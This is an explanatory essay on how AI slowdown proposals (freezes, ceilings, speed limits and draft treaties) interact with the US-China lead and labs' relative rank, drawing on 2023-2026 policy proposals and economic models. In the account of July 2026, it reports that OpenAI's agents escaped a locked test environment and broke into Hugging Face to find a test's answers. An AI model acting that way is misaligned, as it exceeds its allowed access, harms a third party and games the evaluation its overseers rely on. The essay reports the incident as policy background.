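# Rank-Order Effects as an Obstacle to Coordinated AI Slowdowns

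## Proposals to slow AI, and who leads and who trails

The rank-order effect is the tendency of a slowdown in AI development to preserve the existing order of competitors, together with the resistance this causes among those who are behind. If all developers stop at once, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts, while the others lose the chance to catch up during that time. A trailing developer may therefore refuse to stop even if it fully agrees that all of them need to.

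The leader is the lab or state with the most capable AI at a given time. A trailing competitor is a lab or state behind the leader that could plausibly catch up or matter to an agreement. The gap is the distance between them, measured in points on a test or in months.

A slowdown is any agreed or imposed measure that makes AI capabilities advance more slowly. A freeze stops all parties from advancing for a time. A ceiling bars everyone from exceeding a fixed level of capability or training compute (compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that labs use to train and run models). A speed limit caps the rate of advance or requires a wait between steps. The example of the runners describes a freeze; ceilings and speed limits can change the gap between leaders and trailers in other ways.

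### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The first proposal to draw wide attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The proposal, remembered as the pause letter, was strictly for a temporary ceiling, since a lab with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4. No leading lab stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thinks little of the idea. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so nobody could have used the extra time well.

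Proposals to slow AI resurfaced in the summer of 2026, this time from inside the industry. On June 4 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development, the first frontier lab to do so openly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

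"Pacing the Frontier", a petition from more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, followed a week later. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The petition, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Its reason for appealing to a government is that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

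Amodei went further on September 12. As recently as January he had held that slowing down was impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. Now he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone.
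2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy of this kind would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Keeping that lead makes the strategy attractive to American readers, but it also means that the country in second place stays behind.

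In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China about safety.

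The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. After a lab finishes a significantly more capable frontier model, it would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

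How much time do these measures buy? The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, ran them through its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, with wide uncertainty around the figures for the longer wait:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
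| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and about 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The delay in the first row is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is paused. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates that delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic probably loses less ground to its competitors than a six-week pause would suggest.

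OpenAI has stopped parts of its own work too, because of accidents and not under any agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. A second training pause followed in September. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have together cost the company weeks to months, on the reckoning of Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

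The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes stricter limits. It begins with a stopgap freeze, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government would then require them to use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. An alternative rule would let only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier take part in AI research. The same group's longer plan, AI 2040, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

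### Who is ahead, and by how much

The leading AI companies are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI (now part of SpaceX) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53 times in 100. Behind these four were the Chinese companies Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424, the French company Mistral at 1,416, and Meta, one of the richest American companies, at 1,335. These scores are nine months old, and the top rankings change quickly.

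The best American model led the best Chinese one, from ByteDance, by 39 points, or 2.7%. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". Other estimates differ. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3% by October.

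The race between the US and China looks much less like a tie when the gap is estimated in months. DeepSeek acknowledges in its own technical paper that its V4 model trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model in April and found a lag of about 8 months (CAISI, 2026). Dan Wang puts the American lead at 6 to 9 months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12. The AI Futures Project estimates 4 to 8 months.

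Much of this disagreement is about units. A chess-style scale has no natural zero, so describing the gap as 2.7% of a score means very little. The gap is easier to interpret as time. The best American model scored 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a rise of roughly 7.5 points a month, so the 39-point gap is about five months. "Effectively closed" and "five months behind" can describe the same data, and whether five months is a small gap depends on how much a lab can do in that time.

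Some of the disagreement is real, however. Arena records which answers people prefer, while CAISI used a suite of capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI warns that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site. The date of measurement also matters, because one strong release can halve the gap for a few weeks. CAISI compares publicly available models, but labs hold stronger ones back. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach, for example, was an unreleased research system. If American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, public scores understate the American lead.

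It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The percentages above shrank through most of 2026, but in the spring the Council on Foreign Relations thought the gap might be widening because American labs use AI to speed up their own research. A November headline by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

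### Compute, energy and open models

The United States has far more AI compute than China. Parrack puts the ratio at about 9 to 1, and Wang at roughly 7 to 1. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, worked out from these that the buildings could draw 286 megawatts, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

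The 7% figure compares roughly two buildings' worth of chips, so it should not be taken as a comparison of the two countries. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Colossus 2 is the extreme case among American sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts an even larger gap, with Huawei producing roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, but this compares two manufacturers, and Nvidia sells to the whole world.

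A shortage of chips, not electricity, holds China back. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford index, lists energy infrastructure among the areas where China leads, along with patents and industrial robots. Cottier and Bye write that US export controls keep Huawei behind on both performance and efficiency. Its 910C chip does about three quarters as much work as an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as an H100.

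China is only months behind the US with a ninth of the compute, partly because research does not speed up in proportion to chips. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Chinese firms also work more leanly, though Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think they may lose some performance by doing so.

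The rest of the followers' progress comes largely from borrowing leaders' work. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets followers catch up cheaply. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", a phrase Willison quotes from Anthropic's statement on open-weight models.

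China is strong in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DW (2026) describes how Chinese companies responded to the chip curbs by putting their effort into dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. In March the best open model on Arena was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, 49 points behind the best closed model. Open weights make it harder to treat AI development as a race between two competitors, because anyone who downloads a model can start from where its maker had got to. They also increase the number of competitors. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American frontier developers against a changing group of dozens in China.

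Borrowing also explains why the AI Futures Project gives two figures for the American lead. It puts the lead in raw capability at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because there would be no newer American models to distil and fewer new American ideas to copy. On these estimates, the United States could slow down without China for about a year before losing its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that this would probably need China's agreement.

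## How freezes, ceilings and speed limits change the gap

Whether China would agree to slow down depends partly on where it would end up relative to its competitors, and that varies a lot with the type of slowdown. A freeze keeps the order of competitors as it is. A ceiling tends to close the gap between them. A speed limit can widen or close the gap, depending on who has to obey it. An invented example with two labs shows how.

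The leader starts at 100 capability points and the follower at 88. Both gain 2 points a month, so the gap is 12 points, or 6 months of the follower's work. After twelve months they stand as follows:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 112 | 12 | 6 months |
| Freeze | 100 | 88 | 12 | 6 months, once the freeze ends |
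| Ceiling at 106 | 106 | 106 | 0 | None |
| Half speed for both | 112 | 100 | 12 | 12 months |
| Half speed for the leader only | 112 | 112 | 0 | None |

Under the ceiling, the leader reaches 106 in month 3 and then has to wait, and the follower catches up in month 9. If both labs go at half speed, the follower is no further behind in points, but it needs a year to reach the leader's current level. A compulsory wait between model generations, like the one Amodei proposes, would similarly lengthen the time gap if it applied to every lab. If only the leader slows down, the labs are level after a year, and the follower goes ahead the month after. Any rule that the leading country adopts alone belongs in this last row.

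The effect also depends on the ceiling's height. A ceiling of 100 would stop the leader at once, and the follower would catch up in six months. A ceiling of 130 would not affect either lab within the year. Both labs would already be above a ceiling of 80, so it would work as a freeze if they could keep their existing models.

A ceiling can also rise over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a ceiling that the US and China would raise together under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between them. If the ceiling in the example started at 106 and rose by 1 point a month, the leader would reach it in month 6 and the follower in month 18. Because the follower can advance faster than the ceiling rises, the gap would still close, but later than under a fixed ceiling.

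In the table, the gap is 12 points with or without the freeze, but only because the two labs were equally fast. A follower gaining 3 points a month would have caught up by the end of the year, and a freeze would prevent that. If the leader were faster, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its own research, a freeze would keep the follower from falling further behind.

### When the follower borrows from the leader

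The example treats the follower's speed as its own, but a follower that borrows from the leader slows down when the leader does. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by splitting a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

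T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose that 1.6 of the follower's 2 points a month come from the leader. Then a, the speed of the follower's own research, is 0.4 points a month, δ is about 13%, and a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months instead of 6. Two rows of the table also change. The follower reaches the ceiling around month 15 instead of month 9. If only the leader slows to half speed, the follower is still 6 points behind after a year, and the gap eventually settles at about 4.5 points. The leader would lose its lead only if it slowed to less than 0.4 points a month.

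How much followers borrow is uncertain. Gan estimates 81% by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's two figures for the American lead, so the estimate is not an independent check on those figures. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94% if the lead is 4 months and 58% if it is 8 months.

Parrack estimates that a leading US lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one at equal capability. This suggests a much more self-reliant follower than Gan's baseline, in which the leader is more than seven times as fast. When Gan raises the follower's own research to between 42% and 71% of the leader's speed, the follower catches a halted leader in 6 to 7.6 months. If Parrack is right, a Chinese lab would catch a halted US leader in little more than the six months or so by which the US leads today.

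Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also expect that a pause by the US alone would gain only about six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

The essay *America First* takes the opposite view of how much China depends on American labs. It argues that if Chinese labs mostly follow American ones, coordination among American labs might slow everyone and keep the American lead without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. It also notes that labs could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. This would slow followers while hardly slowing leaders, so a follower has good reason to ask what a leader is doing in private.

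The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are so far from secure against theft by a foreign government's spies that racing to superhuman AI might hand it to China almost immediately. A leader that slowed its research and hurried to improve its security might therefore end up with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

### What builds up during a freeze

Overhang is the stock of unused means for improving AI that builds up during a slowdown. Chips keep arriving, labs keep collecting data, and researchers think of algorithms they aren't yet allowed to use. When the slowdown ends, labs can put all these to work at once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, a main objection to a simple six-month pause is that this overhang would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump.

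With overhang, the same lead in points represents less time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. On those assumptions, both labs in the simple example would gain 4 points a month after a one-year freeze, so the 12-point gap would represent three months of work instead of six. In Gan's fuller model, where extra compute speeds up research but not borrowing, the time a follower needs to catch a frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

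Meanwhile the gap as usually stated, in calendar months, moves in the opposite direction. If everyone had frozen on the day CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 at 8 months behind, V4 would have been 20 months behind a year later, because American labs would have passed its level 20 months earlier. Anyone tracking the gap this way would think China was falling behind when it could catch up faster than before.

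Overhang benefits whichever side accumulates more of it. Without intervention, the United States would probably accumulate more chip overhang, since it already has so much more compute. Its labs could also restart quickly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a lab starting a year late could advance as fast as it would have a year earlier while using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half.

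Algorithms are harder to hold back. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a set of known techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had capped the size of training runs. It concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. Data can also accumulate during a freeze. The AI Futures Project warns that if a freeze makes companies use all their compute to serve customers, they might generate training data in advance for later use. A follower could also save answers from the leader's public models and use them for distillation when the freeze ends.

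Compute could build up enormously during a long agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect for Plan A, which would hold back software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing. Compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. Under Gan's milder assumption about compute, the 2033 explosion would be 10 times as fast instead of 25 and would take about five weeks, which is still shorter than a lead of several months.

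Forethought leans towards a deal in which countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less overhang, the built-up capacity that countries could quickly turn into AI progress if the deal failed. But it would also preserve the American advantage in chips, so reducing overhang can make the rank-order effect worse.

### Secret projects

Under a freeze, a follower that cheats first has to make up 12 points, which gives the leader some time to notice and restart. Under a ceiling that has already brought both labs to 106, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan's formal model also finds that, between equals, there is no time to respond before a cheater moves ahead. Even a follower six months behind could catch a frozen leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. The designs most favorable to followers therefore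 need the strictest monitoring.

Secretly breaking a freeze does not guarantee winning. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month freeze and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to borrow from, and its own research is slow. The result could easily be different with a more self-reliant follower.

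Hidden chips are probably a smaller threat to the ranking of countries than cheating inside known data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. If each country hid the same share of its chips, the United States would also have about nine times as much hidden compute as China.

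### The AI Futures Project's options for American labs

Besides the stopgap freeze, the compute shares and the rule about older models, the AI Futures Project suggests a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would keep that risk below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this the best of its ideas and the hardest to carry out well.

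All American companies would have to obey the compute shares, so among those companies the shares would work much like a speed limit. They would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable, down from the roughly half that Gan assumes labs use now. On Gan's figures for the returns to compute, that tenfold cut would slow research to about a third of its current speed, and a six-month gap between two American labs would grow to about 19 months. The lab with the most chips would still do the most research.

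Trailing labs would get something in return, because the published safety research would lead to capability advances that everyone could use. The AI Futures Project assumes that this research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would.

The rule about older models helps trailing labs more. At present a leader can use its newest model for research before anyone outside has seen it. Making every lab wait nine months before using a new model for research would remove most of that advantage. In the example, the leader's nine-month-old model is at 82 points and the follower's is at 70, but if the leader sells access to its model, both labs can use it for research. A Chinese lab would not have to obey the rule, so it could use the newest public American model for research months before the company that made it could.

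China would be free to ignore all of these rules, so of the two countries, they would limit only the leader. Gan simulated similar rules against a follower that keeps racing. The leader stays ahead in every case below, but by very different margins. The margin is the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted at the worst possible moment.

| Rule for the leader | Smallest margin | Chance of a global catastrophe |
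|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months | 80% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 0 | 29% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% |
| Only older models in AI research | 3.9 months | 87% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1.5 months | 97% |

This disagrees sharply with the AI Futures Project, which objects that fixed compute shares add most of their delay while models are still fairly weak. It would rather slow the late stages, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety work. In Gan's simulation, rules that slow the late stages perform worst, because the leader slows down just when the follower can catch up with an equally dangerous model.

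The percentages deserve little weight because they rest on the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of disaster in a full-speed race, and on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger lasts until both have finished, the risk is 86% or more under every rule in the table. The reasoning about timing is more reliable, and it suggests that delaying late is a good idea if the rival delays too but risky if it does not.

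### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Its main limits are on training compute, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that chips perform:

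- States would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- For models that already exist, they would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring.

Scher and colleagues deliberately put the main limit slightly below the level of models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Labs could keep using those models, so for the top companies the treaty would work much like a freeze, and whoever had the best model when it took effect would keep it. For a country with no such model, the treaty would be a ceiling that still let it develop models up to the limit.

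A fixed limit on compute also allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well above what DeepSeek used for V3. Both leaders and followers could then pass the old frontier without breaking the limit. To prevent this, the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable and restricts the larger permitted runs to a list of approved techniques.

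Scher and colleagues admit that one drawback of their plan is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American labs would keep their existing models, but their advantage is largely in having more chips and newer methods to build the next ones, and the treaty would leave them little chance to use either. China would also get a veto equal to America's on the council governing the agreement.

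### Surrender or lock-in

People on the leading side tend to call a slowdown a surrender, while those on the trailing side tend to call it a lock-in. Often the two sides have different slowdown designs in mind.

Forethought objects that Plan A would shrink the United States' lead over China. The US share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Labs would also have to publish their algorithms, so China would catch up there too. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like a version that does more to keep the present balance. Astral Codex Ten describes the narrowing gap as a reason China might sign, since China is currently losing and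 would gain from an enforced tie.

The follower's complaint applies much better to a freeze or an equal speed limit. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. A freeze would keep China as far behind the United States as it is now, and a speed limit that halved everyone's pace would double the time China needed to reach the United States' present level.

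Both sides could object to the MIRI draft treaty. An American official could fairly call it a surrender, because the United States could no longer use its chips to extend its lead. A Chinese official could call it a lock-in, because the best existing models would still be American. Raising the compute limit well above the American frontier would address the Chinese objection, but it would also let China catch up and allow both countries to build the more dangerous models that the treaty is meant to prevent.

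## Why relative position matters to competitors

Calling a slowdown a lock-in assumes that being second is bad. A follower with useful and safe models might not care that someone else's are better, and then a freeze would delay its progress without harming its standing. But it could care if first place brings greater rewards, if the thing both sides want is worth less to each when the other has more of it, or if the leader might use its strength against the follower. Discussions of AI competition often treat these reasons as one, although they lead to different conclusions about which slowdowns a follower would resist.

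### Prizes for rank and positional goods

The economics of prizes for rank began with workplaces. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed firms that pay workers according to their place and not their output. In the simplest version two equally able workers compete for a first prize W₁ and a second prize W₂, and each one's output is effort plus luck. A worker keeps trying harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

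(W₁ − W₂) × the increase in the chance of winning.

When workers compete for a higher and a lower prize, their effort depends only on the difference between the two. Prizes of 100 and 60 produce the same effort as prizes of 60 and 20. If the workers don't mind risk, a firm that sets the right difference gets effort as efficient as it would by paying for output.

In this model, competitors care about rank only because second place brings a smaller prize than first. If a freeze settled the contest, the follower's expected loss would be the difference between the two prizes multiplied by its chance of overtaking the leader. A follower close behind the leader would therefore lose much more than one with no realistic chance of catching up.

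Positional goods are things whose value depends on how much other people have, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Robert Frank argued that people competing for such goods could all gain by holding back together, since equal restraint leaves everyone's rank unchanged. The usual argument for a coordinated slowdown is similar, but it appeals less to anyone who expected to move up.

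AI is only partly a positional good. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to selected partners in April, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Those fixes make Firefox's users safer whether or not anyone else has such a model. But the model can also find and combine flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had reached this level first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The model is most valuable for such an attack while the other side has nothing comparable.

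### Relative gains between states

Political scientists have debated a similar problem since the 1980s in terms of relative gains, or how much one party gains compared with a rival. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often refuse deals that would benefit them, because the deals would benefit a rival more. With no world government to protect them, they worry about what a stronger rival might do later.

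Suppose a deal would give one country 10 units of benefit and another 6. If each cares only about the difference between them, the deal is worth +4 to the first and −4 to the second, so the second refuses. If they split the 16 units equally, the deal is worth zero to both. Any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so no division of the benefits can make both better off.

Most rivals presumably care about their own gains as well. Let each side value a deal at its own gain minus r times its rival's gain, where r runs from 0 (indifference to the rival) to 1 (concern for the difference alone). If one side gets 10, the other will accept only the following:

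| r | What the other side needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0 |
| 0.5 | More than 5 |
| 0.8 | More than 8 |
| 1 | More than 10, which the first side would refuse |

Grieco used an equivalent formula and expected r, the weight on relative position, to be higher between enemies than between allies. The extreme case, in which a government cares only about the difference between the two countries, fits AI badly. A disaster that lowered both countries' payoffs by 100 would leave the difference unchanged, so such a government would have no reason to prevent it. It is hard to believe that any government thinks this way. At more moderate values of r, an unequal slowdown is possible if it makes both sides enough safer.

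Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but matters less when there are many. Suppose that each of eleven states compares itself with the average of the other ten, and two of them make a deal worth 10 to each. Each of the two gains 10 while its ten rivals gain an average of 1, so it comes out 9 ahead. If there were only two states, the same deal would put neither ahead.

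Snidal's two states gain on the outsiders, whereas two labs that slow down lose ground to them. If two of eleven labs each gave up 10 points of progress, each would lose 9 points relative to the average of its rivals. Having more competitors therefore makes a partial slowdown harder, at least for labs that worry about their rank. A slowdown that includes every lab leaves no outsiders to gain on, so it doesn't offer the advantage that Snidal's states get either.

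Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, thought the debate over what states care about was misplaced. In his model, every state wants only to do as well as possible for itself, but an unequal deal is dangerous if the state that gains more can later use its gains to attack successfully. States can accept unequal deals when an attacker would lose so much by fighting that a moderate advantage wouldn't make an attack worthwhile, but not when it would lose little.

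Research on trade gives this some support. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) cites work by Gowa and Mansfield, who found that countries trade more freely with their military allies than across alliances. Powell's account would predict this pattern, although countries may also just get on better with their allies.

### What survey experiments find

Surveys can help show whether people dislike a rival's gains even when those gains pose no obvious threat. For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Mutz and Kim asked 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about an invented trade policy. They randomly told each person that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them, that the reverse would happen, or that both would gain.

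Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. When one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one, only 22% were in favour. But as long as the United States gained, it made no difference on average whether the partner gained or lost. Support in the two groups was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. However, people who valued hierarchy between groups, and people who already thought that trade helps one country at the other's expense, preferred the partner to lose.

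Yeung and Quek suspected that two feelings were cancelling out. A partner that loses jobs falls behind, which some respondents might like, but it also suffers, which they might not. In August 2018, during the trade war between the US and China, Yeung and Quek ran an experiment with 1,733 Americans that separated the two. Some respondents read about a policy that would benefit both countries, and half of these also read that the other country would gain significantly more. Support ran from 0 to 6:

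| Partner | Both gain | Both gain, partner gains more | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| An unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |

Support fell more when the partner was China, which fits Powell's argument because China is the more plausible threat. But with about 200 people per group, the difference between the two falls could be chance. Other respondents read about a policy that would help Americans and hurt the partner. Learning that the partner would lose more than Americans gained lowered their support by 0.57 points when the partner was China and 0.80 points when it was the unnamed country. So people mind a rival gaining more, but they don't much want to hurt it either.

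Even respondents who knew China would gain more slightly favoured the deal on average. That suggests a fairly low r, at least for trade and among the American public. Governments may think differently about a technology with military uses, and these respondents lived in the richer and stronger country. A better comparison for a trailing state would be a survey of Chinese citizens about an AI freeze that left the United States ahead.

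### What a lead can be used for

On Powell's account, a follower should worry about a lead to the extent that the leader can use it. Amodei has argued that Chinese projects in the lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Building the drones takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, none of which a better benchmark score provides.

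Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, hospitals and government offices. An American company might have the best model in September and a Chinese company in October. Neither is good evidence of what one country could do to the other. A Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair would be a serious advantage, whether or not China was first on a leaderboard.

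This correction is useful, but it applies better to drones than to software. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability in hacking or in coordinating drone swarms within weeks. For swarms, that timeline assumes the drones already exist, whereas hacking requires little beyond the model and enough chips to run it. If Anthropic is right about the speed, even a lead of a few months could matter in cyberattacks, while a lead in most other areas would have to last years to change the balance of power.

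### Whether a lead lasts

The most detailed attempt to work out when an early lead becomes permanent is Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. It models two economies in a world where AI can do any work that people can. The follower may trail in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Once any initial head start has run out, the quality gap changes each year by

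λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in use).

The disagreement about AI is mainly over whether λ is negative or positive. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. With λ at −0.14 and no other influences, the gap halves in five years. At 0.5, the highest value in the report, the gap doubles in about 17 months.

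A lead can grow even when λ is negative. Wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, at a rate β, and better AI is used more widely, at a rate ρ. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, that product is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.3 each would be enough, since their product is 0.09. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead use its higher income to buy more chips, learn from using them, and increase its income further.

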